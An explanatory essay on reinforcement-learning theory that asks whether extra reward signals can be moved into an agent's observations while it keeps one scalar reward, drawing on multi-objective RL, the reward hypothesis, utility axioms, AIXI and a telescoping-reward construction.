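# One reward or several: can extra reward signals be moved into a reinforcement-learning agent's observations without loss?

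## Rewards, observations and what "equivalent" could mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring a high total of a numerical signal called the reward. In the standard setting, the agent receives one such number at each step, even when the designer cares about several things, such as how fast a machine works and how much damage it does. Some researchers hold that an agent with several goals needs a separate reward for each. Others reply that nothing is lost if the designer keeps a single reward and adds the remaining signals to the agent's observations. Whether the two arrangements are equivalent depends on what each contains and on what "equivalent" means.

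### The interaction loop

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's reinforcement-learning textbook, divides the problem into an agent, which makes the decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. At each discrete time step t, the agent receives some description of the environment's state, Sₜ, and chooses an action, Aₜ. One step later it receives a reward, Rₜ₊₁, and finds itself in a new state, Sₜ₊₁. The environment includes a robot's own motors and sensors. It also includes the calculation of the reward, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will.

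States and actions can be as complex as the task requires. In one of the chapter's examples, the agent runs a bioreactor, a vat of nutrients and bacteria. The state is a list of sensor readings and ingredients, and each action combines a target temperature and a target stirring rate. But rewards in the chapter "are always single numbers", known as scalar rewards. This convention rests on the reward hypothesis, the claim that every goal can be expressed as maximising the expected total of one number.

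The usual mathematical model of the loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a function

p(s′, r | s, a)

that gives the probability of moving to state s′ and receiving reward r when the agent takes action a in state s. (Many works list a separate reward function instead of folding the reward into p; the difference is one of bookkeeping.) "Markov" refers to a condition on the state. The state must include every aspect of the past that makes a difference to the future, so that earlier states and actions add nothing to the prediction. A Markov reward, likewise, depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state, and not on anything earlier.

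Sutton and Barto illustrate the model with a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, go back and recharge. A search that starts on a low battery leaves the charge low with probability β and drains the battery with probability 1 − β, in which case someone has to rescue the robot. Each can brings a reward of +1 and each rescue a reward of −3. The single reward thus combines two concerns, collecting cans and avoiding rescues, and treats one rescue as canceling out three cans.

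A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action, given what the agent has received. In an MDP the current state is enough, so π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. The agent has to maximise the expected return. The return G is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

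Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give a sense of the scale. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it lies ten steps ahead and for little more than 0.004 if it lies a hundred steps ahead. The value function of a policy assigns to each state s the return that the agent will get on average if it starts there and follows the policy from then on:

V(s) = E[G | S₀ = s]

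where E stands for the average over everything that chance may bring.

Agents often do not see the whole state. The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) covers this case by adding two parts to the MDP. *Visual processing in context of reinforcement learning* (2022) lists these as an observation space Ω, the set of things the agent can perceive, and an observation function O, which gives the probability of each observation after the agent acts in a given state. The environment still moves from state to state by Markov rules, but, as *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) describes the model, the agent receives an observation instead of the state.

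A single observation may leave out something that matters, so the agent may need the history, which is the full record of observations, rewards and actions so far. Legg and Hutter define policies on histories, so π(a₃ | o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂) is the probability of the third action given everything before it. They call whatever the agent receives at a step a perception, and divide it into the reward, which the agent has to maximise, and the observation, which is everything else. In an ordinary MDP, the observation is the state.

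Their Two Coins game illustrates these terms. A player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and, if the guess is right, keeps both coins, which are worth a dollar together. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is zero or one dollar. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. If the coins may be biased, a good policy uses the history to count results over many rounds and adjust its guesses.

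### Several rewards at once

Now suppose the agent receives a vector reward at each step, which is a list of numbers r₁ to rₖ, one for each of k objectives. (Subscripts on the small r number the objectives, unlike those on the capital R, which number the time steps.) A multi-objective MDP is the same as an ordinary MDP except that its reward is a vector, as *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. The return and the value of a policy also become vectors, with one entry per objective.

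A vector does not by itself determine which policy to prefer, because one component can improve while another gets worse. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) therefore add a function that turns the vector into a single number. They call it a utility function, which is also commonly called a scalarisation function and is written f here.

Take a delivery robot whose owner cares about speed and about breakages. At each step r₁ is minus the number of minutes spent and r₂ is minus the number of parcels broken. Over a shift, without discounting, a hurried policy might earn a return of (−40, −2) and a careful one (−60, 0). The simplest scalarisation function is linear, a weighted sum:

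f(G₁, G₂) = w₁G₁ + w₂G₂

If each minute has weight 1 and each broken parcel has weight 5, the hurried policy scores −50 and the careful one −60, so the owner should prefer the hurried policy. If the weight for each broken parcel is 15 instead, the hurried policy scores −70, which is lower than the careful policy's score.

A linear function subtracts the same amount for every breakage, but the owner may not weigh every breakage equally. Perhaps the customer tolerates one broken parcel per shift, while a second brings the owner a penalty worth 100 minutes. The scalarisation function is then nonlinear. It returns G₁ when the robot has broken at most one parcel and G₁ − 100 otherwise. The hurried policy now scores −140 and the careful one still scores −60, while an intermediate policy that takes 50 minutes and breaks one parcel scores −50, the best of the three. The penalty for a breakage now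 depends on how many parcels the robot has already broken that shift. Other nonlinear functions behave differently. An example in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) multiplies the two objectives, so the result is zero if either one is zero.

If the function f is linear, the owner can weight the rewards at each step and then add them up, or add them first and weight the totals, and get the same result. If f is nonlinear, the order matters. When outcomes are random, the literature distinguishes the expected scalarised return (ESR), which applies f to each outcome's return and then averages, from the scalarised expected return (SER), which averages the vector returns and then applies f.

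If f is unknown in advance or may change, the agent may have to find a coverage set, which is a set of policies that contains a best one for every scalarisation function under consideration. If the robot's weights are linear and it can choose only between the hurried and careful policies, the coverage set contains both, because the hurried policy is best when a parcel counts for less than 10 minutes and the careful policy is best when it counts for more.

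### What rerouting changes

Rerouting means showing the extra reward signals to the agent as observations while keeping one scalar reward. Before the change, the agent receives at each step

(o, r₁, r₂, …, rₖ)

where o is the observation and the k remaining numbers form a vector reward. After the change it receives

observation (o, r₂, …, rₖ) and reward r′.

Mertens and colleagues describe a planner that decides each day how to divide three tasks involving toxic substances among three employees. In the multi-objective version, the reward is a vector of three numbers, each the negative of the dose one employee received that day. They note that under successor features, a technique that predicts future totals of chosen features of a situation, the doses would be added to the state instead of forming a reward vector.

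The formal statement does not specify r′. The simplest choice is r′ = r₁. Speed is then the delivery robot's only objective, and it observes a broken parcel as a fact about its surroundings, like a closed door. A breakage affects its total reward only if it causes a delay, immediately or later.

A designer could instead set r′ = w₁r₁ + … + wₖrₖ. Breakages are then part of both what the robot observes and the reward it has to maximise, and the designer has to choose their weight before the robot starts.

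The widest choice lets r′ depend on the history. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, write down a general recipe. If u is a function that scores whole histories, let the reward for a step be the change that the step makes to the score:

r′ = u(history including this step) − u(history before it)

For the owner with the 100-minute penalty, the robot would lose one point for every minute and another hundred when it broke its second parcel. Over the hurried shift, this sums to −140, the same value the nonlinear f assigned to the total. Calculating these rewards here requires only a running tally of the reward vector, kept as part of what the agent observes, rather than the entire record. Some multi-objective algorithms already keep such a tally. For example, the generic version of Q-learning (a method that estimates the value of each action) in *Issues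 with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) maintains a vector of the discounted return to date.

The source of r′ can also vary. In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021) treat reward as a function of the history, the action and the new observation, which may simply read off a designated signal inside the observation. On that reading, a number is a "reward" because of how the agent uses it. Bowling and colleagues distinguish between rewards that the agent can compute from its own observations and rewards supplied by an outside observer, who may see more than the agent does.

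### Four things "equivalent" might mean

The weakest claim is that the agent receives the same information under both arrangements, meaning that someone who sees the rerouted signals can reconstruct the original ones. This is immediate if r′ = r₁. If r′ is a weighted sum with known weights and w₁ is not zero, subtracting the visible terms and dividing by w₁ recovers r₁. If r′ depends on the history, it may hide r₁, for example by arriving only at the end of the shift. The designer would then have to keep r₁ among the observations as well. Majeed (2021) can remark in this informational sense, in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, that it matters little whether the agent receives the reward separately or as part of its percept, his word for the agent's input. In the Two Coins game, the reward carries no information beyond the fallen coins and the player's own guess, but it still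 defines what the player is trying to do.

Equivalence may also mean that every policy possible under one arrangement has a counterpart under the other that acts the same way in the same circumstances. Whether this holds depends on what a policy may take as input. If policies take the whole history as input, including rewards, as in Legg and Hutter, then a way to translate histories back and forth between the arrangements also gives a way to translate policies. If policies depend only on the current state, as in Sutton and Barto, the reward is not an input, so moving r₂ into the observation lets the robot slow down because it has just broken something, which it could not do before.

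Most of the dispute is about two stronger claims. The first is that the same policies count as best. For a vector reward, this claim has no definite meaning until we specify a scalarisation function f and whether it applies before or after averaging. The claim is then that the policies with the highest expected total of r′ are exactly those that are best under the chosen criterion. If f is unknown or may change, the claim must hold for each candidate f, possibly with a different r′ for each.

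"Best" can be read more or less strictly. Under the classical view, two reward functions are equivalent if they make the same policies optimal. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) find this too coarse. In a small grid with a goal in one cell and a fire in another, two reward functions can agree that the shortest path to the goal is best but disagree on whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still forever. The paper therefore considers three richer specifications: a set of acceptable policies, each of which must score higher than every policy outside the set; a partial ordering of policies from better to worse; and a partial ordering of trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that a policy may produce. Bowling and colleagues also use an ordering, and count a reward as matching a goal only if it ranks any two policies as the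 goal does. Moving a reward signal into the observations might preserve the optimal policies but change how other policies rank.

The other contested claim is that the agent learns these policies just as readily. Abel and colleagues note that reward defines the task and can also lay a trail of "bread crumbs" that helps the agent learn to solve it. In reward shaping, designers add intermediate rewards to speed up learning and, in the best-known form of the method, choose them so that the optimal policy stays the same. Two arrangements can therefore have the same optimal policy but differ in how long an agent takes to find it. A natural measure of learning speed is the number of steps of experience an agent needs before its policy comes within a set margin of the best one.

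Unlike the other three claims, this one refers to a learning algorithm as well as to a task. According to Sutton and Barto, almost all reinforcement-learning algorithms estimate value functions. They use observations as input to predict the return, which is built up from rewards. If breakages are a component of the reward, an algorithm that estimates vector values learns to forecast how many breakages will follow from each action. If breakages are observations instead and r′ is speed alone, the algorithm uses past breakages to help forecast delivery times, but the value function itself does not require a forecast of future breakages.

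## The case that one number is enough

The view that a single reward can serve any goal goes back to the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton proposed in 2004. Sutton holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" (quoted in Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*) can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal that the agent receives. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, by Abel and colleagues, quotes a passage from Sutton and Barto's textbook in which "maximise" means that the agent always tries to increase its reward, though it may never reach the highest possible total.

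The hypothesis matters to Sutton because of how he understands intelligence. In a 2021 discussion on AIhub, he called it "just the computational part of the ability to achieve goals", a definition that the computer scientist John McCarthy had given in 1998. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and a single reward can express every goal, then, as Bowling and colleagues point out, succeeding at reinforcement learning is enough to build AI. The argument fails if there is a goal that no single reward can express.

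### "Reward is Enough"

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further in "Reward is Enough" (2021), proposing that intelligence and its associated abilities, such as perception, language and social skill, serve to maximise reward. This explains where intelligence comes from, which is a separate question from the reward hypothesis's account of what a goal is. Someone could accept that a scalar reward can express every goal and still doubt that an agent would learn to talk by maximising one.

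The passages about goals in *Reward is enough* matter more to the dispute about extra signals. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) quote them in *Scalar reward is not enough* in order to argue against them. One passage defines reward as "a special scalar observation". On this definition, the agent already observes the reward, which is special because the agent tries to maximise its total. Another passage claims that one number can represent several objectives at once, each with its own weight, as well as a preference between sooner and later rewards and a taste for risk or an aversion to it.

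The delivery robot that trades minutes against broken parcels is an example of a weighted combination. A single reward can also handle trade-offs over time, through the discount factor γ. An agent choosing between a reward of 5 now and 10 in three steps will wait if γ is 0.9, because the later reward is then worth 7.29, but not if γ is 0.5, because it is then worth 1.25. The shape of the reward can express attitudes to risk. Suppose one route takes either 40 or 80 minutes, with equal chances, and another always takes 62. If the reward is minus the number of minutes, the first route is better, with an average of −60. If the reward is minus the square of the number of minutes, given on arrival, the first route averages −4,000 and the second scores −3,844, so this reward, still a single number, makes the robot risk-averse and the second route better.

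"Reward is enough" acknowledges that other researchers study multi-objective and risk-sensitive learning as separate problems, but it treats both as special cases of maximizing a single scalar reward. It argues that a solution to a special case rarely carries over to other problems, while a solution to the general problem covers them all. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a scalar is a vector with one entry, which would make vector rewards the general case.

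A single reward also directs an agent's various abilities toward one goal. McGill University's *Reward is Enough*, a set of course slides on the paper, uses the Go program AlphaGo as its example. Earlier programmers had treated the parts of the game separately, using pattern recognition for the shapes that stones make, local search for tactics, and combinatorial game theory for endgames. AlphaGo had the single goal of winning as often as possible, and its play combined all of these. The slides make a similar point about perception. Turning one's head to look takes time, and an agent that maximises a single total can weigh that time against the value of what it might see.

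Go favours the single-reward case, though, because its rules define one objective, and shape and tactics matter only because they help to win. The owner, by contrast, cares about minutes and broken parcels each for its own sake. So although AlphaGo is good evidence that one reward can coordinate many skills, it gives little support to the claim that a single reward can represent many goals.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, consider the harder case of agents that work for people in the open world. They object to rewards based on a human expert's opinion of an action before anyone has seen its consequences, because an agent trained this way cannot discover strategies that the expert undervalues. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened. These can come from instruments, such as a heart-rate monitor or a carbon dioxide sensor, or from people,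 such as a user who reports whether a cake was tasty. They list many such signals, including cost, error rates, exam results, profit and energy consumption.

Silver and Sutton concede that an agent that maximises only one of these signals does not look like a general-purpose assistant that users can steer. They propose a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a single scalar reward. The network might return some function of heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked for a user who wants to get fitter, or exam results for one who wants help with Spanish. Users' reports of how satisfied they are adjust the network, so the choice and combination of signals can change over time. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels, with user feedback as the top-level goal and the measured signals as the low-level goal. They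 add that the feedback can also be regarded as a single reward. The network may draw on dozens of signals, but the agent maximises one number at any moment. Silver and Sutton offer this plan as a sketch and allow that other approaches may work.

### From choice to a single scale

The examples so far show that one number can represent several kinds of goal. A general argument starts from the fact that an agent must choose one action at a time. A robot at a junction may have separate forecasts of travel time, breakages and battery charge, but it can make only one turn, even if left is faster and right is safer for the parcels. If it chooses on a consistent principle, that principle ranks its options. Because the results of actions are uncertain, each option is a gamble, meaning a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities.

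The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when such a ranking amounts to a single numerical scale. They gave four conditions, or axioms, which apply to any gambles A, B and C:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, one is at least as good as the other. The robot's owner must be able to say whether a 40-minute shift with two broken parcels is better than, worse than or exactly as good as a 60-minute shift with none.
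- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. An owner who preferred a van to a bicycle, a bicycle to a drone and a drone to a van would pay a little for each exchange and end up with the original vehicle and less money.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, this does not change when we mix each of them, in the same proportion, with C. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to an identical coin that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.
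- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. If the owner ranks a quick shift above a slow one and a slow one above a wrecked robot, there must be some chance of a wreck at which the gamble on a quick shift is just as good as the slow shift for certain.

A ranking satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, called a utility function, that gives every outcome a number in such a way that the better of two gambles always has the higher average:

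u(p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …) = p₁u(h₁) + p₂u(h₂) + …

where the gamble yields outcome h₁ with probability p₁, and so on.

Continuity guarantees a break-even point for each intermediate outcome, and that point determines the outcome's utility. The quick shift is assigned a utility of 1 and the wreck a utility of 0. If the owner finds a slow shift exactly as good as a 99.9% chance of the quick shift and a 0.1% chance of the wreck, the slow shift has a utility of 0.999. By independence, she can replace the slow shift with this mixture in any larger gamble. Replacing every intermediate outcome this way reduces each gamble to a single probability of getting the quick shift instead of the wreck, and the higher probability is better. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

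The axioms let the owner care about any number of things, provided that she can rank the gambles. Nor does u have to be a weighted sum. A utility function with the 100-minute penalty for a second broken parcel is also valid, and its average over outcomes is the expected scalarised return. (The scalarised expected return, which averages returns before applying u, can violate independence.) Long lists of objectives therefore don't trouble defenders of the scalar view, who see them as descriptions of what goes into the single u that the agent maximises.

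Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented many ways in which human choices depart from the axioms. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge this work, but reply that their result assumes only that a goal can be stated rationally, not that people pursuing it behave rationally. This seems a fair reply for a designer who is deciding what a machine should do, but it has less force if the machine has to learn its goals from people's choices.

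### From a utility to a reward at every step

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result gives one number for a whole outcome. A reinforcement-learning agent receives a number at each step, and the usual algorithms rely on it being a Markov reward. Bowling and colleagues set out to find exactly which goals can be expressed with such a reward.

They take a goal to be a ranking of gambles over finite histories, each a sequence of observations and actions. The ranking does not depend on the environment, which only determines how likely each history is. They count one policy as at least as good as another if the histories it produces rank at least as high at every length beyond some point. This rule covers both tasks that end and tasks that go on forever.

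They also widen the notion of a total. Write x for one step of experience, meaning an observation and the action that follows it. Each step has a reward r(x) and its own discount factor γ(x), between 0 and 1, which applies to everything after it. A history x₁, x₂, x₃ then has the total

r(x₁) + γ(x₁)r(x₂) + γ(x₁)γ(x₂)r(x₃)

If γ is the same number below 1 at every step, this is the ordinary discounted return. If γ is always 1, it is a plain sum, which can also be used to compare average rewards. If γ is 0 at certain steps, rewards after those steps don't count, and the experience is divided into episodes.

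Given the four axioms, one can always define a reward as the change in u at each step. But computing that reward may require a complete memory of the history, which neither the agent nor an outside observer may have. Bowling and colleagues therefore add a fifth axiom, about time, so that a step's effect on the value of what follows depends only on that step.

A ranking contains no amounts, so they first need a way to say that one preference is stronger than another. They use coins for this. Someone who prefers A to B exactly as strongly as C to D will be indifferent between a fair coin that pays A or D and a fair coin that pays B or C. Biased coins can express any other ratio of strengths. Now write x·A for the gamble A with the step x placed in front. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, requires the following two gambles to be equally good for every A, B and x:

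x·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(x)), and otherwise B

x·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(x)), and otherwise A

In terms of utility, this means that

u(x·A) − u(x·B) = γ(x)[u(A) − u(B)]

so the step x multiplies the gap between any two futures by the same factor γ(x). If γ(x) is 1, the axiom has a simple reading. Suppose two histories are equally likely and one of them must begin with an extra step. The person with the goal does not mind which, even if one history is far better than the other, because the delay takes nothing away from either.

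The Markov reward follows from rearranging the equation. It implies that u(x·A) − γ(x)u(A) has the same value whatever A is, so this value depends only on x, and we can call it r(x). Hence, for any history h,

u(x·h) = r(x) + γ(x)u(h)

with a utility of 0 for the empty history. Applying the formula to one step after another produces the total given above. The theorem states that a ranking satisfies all five axioms if and only if such functions u, r and γ exist, and that r is unique apart from its unit of measurement. The discount factor is therefore not something the designer may set for convenience. It is part of the goal, and it determines whether the agent should maximise a discounted return, a plain sum or a total for each episode.

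The fifth axiom can fail for the owner with the 100-minute penalty if the history records only the minutes and breakages of each step. A breakage late in the shift adds no penalty if everything else arrived intact, but it adds 100 minutes if the robot had already broken a parcel at the start. The early breakage therefore increases the difference between a future with one more breakage and a future with none from 0 to 100, and no factor can turn 0 into 100. If every observation also includes the running tally of breakages, the whole penalty can be applied at the step where the tally reaches two, and the axiom holds with γ equal to 1.

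The theorem also covers rewards that come from an outside observer. In this version, the designer ranks histories of her own observations, which can include things the agent missed. The robot's owner, for instance, might hear from customers about damage that the robot never detected. The designer works out r and γ from her own record, multiplies the rewards by the discounts and passes the agent one number per step. The agent adds these numbers up.

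According to Bowling and colleagues, two earlier derivations reach similar conclusions. Silviu Pitis (2019) added three axioms to von Neumann and Morgenstern's and concluded that a fixed discount factor cannot capture every preference we might consider rational, which is a reason to let the factor vary with the state and action. Mehran Shakerinava and Siamak Ravanbakhsh (2022) worked with rankings of state trajectories and used a condition they call memorylessness, which requires that placing the same step in front of two gambles never changes which is better. Bowling and colleagues prove that memorylessness, together with the first four axioms, is equivalent to their own condition if γ is also allowed to exceed 1. Stronger conditions of this kind yield the plain sum of rewards.

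When a single reward cannot express a goal, Bowling and colleagues identify which condition the goal violates. A goal with a hard limit on the average of a second quantity can violate independence and continuity. A goal that penalises variance can violate the condition on time, but the designer can fix this by adding information to the state. They do not argue that such goals are mistaken, and they say their result neither affirms nor refutes the reward hypothesis.

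### Whether anyone can write the number down

David Abel, one of the four people who proved the theorem, drew a more sceptical lesson from it a year later. In *Three Dogmas*, Abel and colleagues list the reward hypothesis as one of three assumptions that reinforcement learning has taken for granted. They want the field to abandon the other two, its focus on environments at the expense of agents and its treatment of learning as a search for a final solution. They are milder about the reward hypothesis, which they say hardly deserves to be called a dogma because it began as a way to organise thinking about goals. They also credit it with much of the field's success. Their concern is that anyone who writes down a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms, whether or not it did so before.

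Abel and colleagues question completeness most strongly. Some philosophers think that values such as happiness and justice are incomparable, and Abel and colleagues ask what currency one would use to measure a walk on the beach against breakfast. The philosopher Ruth Chang, whom they cite, observes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass.

A choice need not express a ranking, so a defender of the scalar view cannot settle the matter by replying that the robot still has to turn left or right. Suppose the owner cannot rank the 40-minute shift with two breakages against the 60-minute shift with none. If she were indifferent between them, she would prefer a 59-minute shift with none to the 40-minute shift, but she may well find that she still cannot say. If forced to choose, she would pick one, but we could not infer a number from her pick.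 The argument from choice therefore assumes completeness and cannot establish it. How much this matters depends on the task. A company that runs delivery robots can probably settle on a price for a broken parcel, but there may be no rate at which a designer can trade justice against happiness.

Even where the axioms hold, the theorem shows only that a suitable reward exists, not what it is. It does reduce the designer's work. Suppose an agent has ten possible observations and two actions, which makes 20 kinds of step and about ten trillion histories of ten steps. A designer whose ranking satisfies the axioms can represent it with 20 rewards and 20 discount factors, and Bowling and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm that constructs these numbers from the ranking. But the algorithm needs that ranking, so someone must be able to compare the gambles it uses. Bowling and colleagues give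 a self-driving taxi as a hard case, because it has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Its designers would have to say how many minutes of delay they would accept to lower the risk of an injury by one in a million, and the theorem does not provide that number. If the observations are camera images instead of ten symbols, nobody could fill in a table of rewards.

The McGill slides also raise this worry about whether "we can even come up with the right reward functions". They describe this as surprisingly easy under certain circumstances and cite the 2021 work on Markov reward by Abel, Dabney and others. That work assumes a finite set of states and a designer who has already done the hardest part, which is specifying which policies or trajectories are better.

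Under Silver and Sutton's plan, nobody has to write the reward down, because the network is supposed to find it from the user's reports of satisfaction. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a forum post written in reply, accepts that agents may gain superhuman abilities from experience but disputes that this plan would make them reliably steerable. The theorem doesn't settle this disagreement, because both sides could agree that a reward matching the user's goals exists and still disagree about whether feedback would lead the network to it.

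## The argument for moving extra signals into the observations

A designer who keeps a single reward can still give the agent the other signals as observations. Commenters on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and AI, once argued about how much this helps, using the example of AIXI, an idealised reinforcement-learning agent devised by Marcus Hutter. They reached a sound answer after a first attempt that was flawed.

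### One reward and millions of pain sensors

Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) describes an agent that outputs an action in each cycle and then receives an input. Each input consists of an observation and a reward, and the agent must maximise the sum of its rewards over a lifetime of m cycles. Hutter separates the two because, he argues, people will eventually be the environment the agent communicates with, and they will want to dictate what is good and what is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Artificial Intelligence* starts with a learner that only has to guess which program is producing its inputs, then counts part of each input as a reward, so that the learner also has to behave well.

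AIXI begins without knowing its environment. It considers every program that could have produced its inputs so far and gives a program q that is ℓ(q) bits long the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so a program ten bits longer than another counts for about a thousandth as much. From cycle k onward, it scores each possible future by multiplying two quantities:

(r(k) + … + r(m)) × (total weight of the programs that would produce this future)

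It then picks the action that makes the sum of these scores as large as possible, on the assumption that it will also choose the best action in every later cycle. (The number in parentheses after r is the cycle.)

No computer could run AIXI, which Hutter calls its major drawback. But the idealisation is useful here because AIXI remembers its whole history, and Hutter argues that no unbiased agent could be more intelligent. If AIXI loses something by having only one reward, the cause cannot be a poor memory or a weak learning algorithm.

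In the forum discussion, a critic of AIXI objected that its reward is a single number, while an animal has millions of pain sensors working in parallel. The critic argued that allowing the reward to take more values would not help, because it would still be one number. The critic added that an animal's many sensors give it some built-in knowledge of what commonly causes pain, so it does not have to learn this by experiment.

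Another commenter called the distinction between one signal and many "bogus", because a 1,024-bit integer has room for sixteen 64-bit integers. The critic replied that this does not work if the agent maximises the sum of its rewards, as AIXI does. The commenter agreed and admitted to having confused AIXI with a different design. For AIXI, code in the environment, not in the agent, must combine all the signals into a utility, which AIXI receives as its reward.

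This is rerouting with a reward r′ that the designer calculates from all the signals. The observation can include the readings of a million pain sensors, which AIXI can use to work out what hurts and where. The critic's point about saving experiments concerns how quickly an agent learns, not what it can be made to pursue.

### Why packing the signals into one number fails

Suppose there are two signals, a and b, both whole numbers from 0 to 999. The designer codes each pair as

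1000a + b

so that (3, 7) becomes 3,007. Nothing is lost, since anyone can recover both signals from the code. The trouble starts when the agent averages. An even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 0) has an average code of 500, which is also the code of (0, 500). An agent that maximises the average code must therefore treat a coin toss for one unit of a as exactly as good as 500 units of b for certain.

Adding up the codes over several steps has a similar effect. The total code is always 1,000 times the total of a plus the total of b. Ten steps that each bring (0, 100) add up to 1,000, the same as one step that brings (1, 0). So an agent that maximises the expected total of the code maximises a weighted sum in which a counts a thousand times as much as b.

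Packing the delivery robot's minutes and breakages in this way would make one broken parcel count as much as 1,000 minutes. The hurried shift, with 40 minutes and two breakages, would score −2,040 and the careful one −60. If the designer put the minutes in the leading position instead, the hurried shift would score −40,002 and the careful one −60,000, so the robot would hurry. Swapping the two signals preserves the information but reverses the robot's choice. With sixteen 64-bit integers, one unit of each would count about 18 quintillion times as much as one unit of the next.

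A cleverer code would have the same problem, because AIXI will maximise the expected total of whatever number c(a, b) the designer assigns to each pair. The code therefore sets a trade-off between the signals, whether or not the designer meant it to. A reward also doesn't have to be decodable to be right. If the owner counts a broken parcel as 5 minutes, a total of −50 could mean 50 minutes with nothing broken or 40 minutes with two breakages. Nobody can recover the signals from that total, but it correctly scores the two shifts the same, since the owner considers them equally bad.

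### A construction that works

The successful version keeps the signals in the observation, where they inform the agent, and calculates the reward from the goal. Suppose that the task ends after T steps and that the designer wants to maximise the expected scalarised return. Call the scalarisation function u, since it now does the work of a utility function. Let r(t) be the vector of signals at step t, and let g(t) be the running tally:

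g(t) = r(1) + r(2) + … + r(t)

with g(0) equal to zero in every component. After rerouting, the agent receives

observation (o, r₁, …, rₖ, g) and reward r′(t) = u(g(t)) − u(g(t−1)).

This follows Bowling and colleagues in setting the reward equal to the change in utility. Here, the utility depends on the history only through the tally.

The first of the proof's two parts shows that the agent can bring about exactly the same range of outcomes under either arrangement. Deleting g and r′ from any history in the new arrangement leaves a history from the original one. Conversely, anyone who knows the original history and u can restore what was deleted by adding up the signals and calculating every r′. The histories therefore correspond one to one. Each policy in the original arrangement has a counterpart that chooses the same actions, with the same probabilities, after each corresponding history.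 The environment responds to those actions as it did before, so both policies produce each sequence of observations, signals and actions with the same probability. This result holds for agents that already see their rewards, as AIXI does, but an agent whose policy ignored reward would gain new options from the move.

The second part concerns what the agent is rewarded for. Over three steps, the new rewards add up to

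[u(g(1)) − u(g(0))] + [u(g(2)) − u(g(1))] + [u(g(3)) − u(g(2))]

Each intermediate utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel, and only u(g(3)) − u(g(0)) is left. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. The same cancellation happens for any number of steps:

r′(1) + … + r′(T) = u(g(T)) − u(0)

Taking the average over everything that chance may bring gives

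E[r′(1) + … + r′(T)] = E[u(g(T))] − u(0)

The first term on the right is the expected scalarised return, and the second is a constant that does not depend on the policy, so the difference between any two policies in expected total r′ equals the difference in their expected scalarised returns. The construction therefore preserves the full ranking of policies, not just which one is best.

The proof does not depend on the shape of u. For example, suppose the goal is to maximise the product of two totals. If the tally is (3, 2), one more unit of the first signal raises the product from 6 to 8, giving a reward of 2. If the tally is (3, 5), the same unit raises the product from 15 to 20, giving a reward of 5. No fixed weight on the first signal could give both rewards, but r′ can because it depends on the tally.

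The equation above describes goals that apply u to each outcome separately, not goals that apply u to the average of the totals, as in the scalarised expected return. Adding the tally to the state gives the agent more situations to tell apart, but it makes r′ a Markov reward. The old tally and the new signals determine both the reward and the next tally, so if the original task was a Markov decision process, the task with the tally added is one too.

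A designer could also give the entire reward, u(g(T)), at the end. The total would differ from the telescoping total only by the constant u(0), so the ranking of policies would be the same. The telescoping version gives the agent feedback on its progress at each step, which may make learning easier.

### The construction with discounting

If later signals count for less, the tally has to be discounted:

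g(t) = r(1) + γr(2) + … + γ^(t−1)r(t)

The agent also discounts its own rewards. If r′ were still the plain difference in u, the agent would shrink the late changes a second time and the sum would no longer telescope. The designer can prevent this by dividing by the discount that the agent is about to apply:

r′(t) = [u(g(t)) − u(g(t−1))] / γ^(t−1)

When the agent multiplies r′(t) by γ^(t−1), the two factors cancel, so the discounted total is again u(g(T)) − u(0). In a task that never ends, the total approaches u(G) − u(0), where G is the full discounted return, if the signals are bounded and u is continuous.

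The agent now has to know the time as well as the tally, because it could not predict its next reward from the tally alone. A signal that arrives at step 100 adds less to the tally than the same signal at step 10, and the divisor also changes from step to step.

Dividing by a shrinking number can also make the rewards very large. r′ stays within fixed limits if u never changes by more than a constant L times the change in the tally. Step t changes the tally by γ^(t−1)r(t), so the size of r′(t) is then at most L times the size of r(t). Any weighted sum meets this condition, and so does a goal that takes the smaller of two totals.

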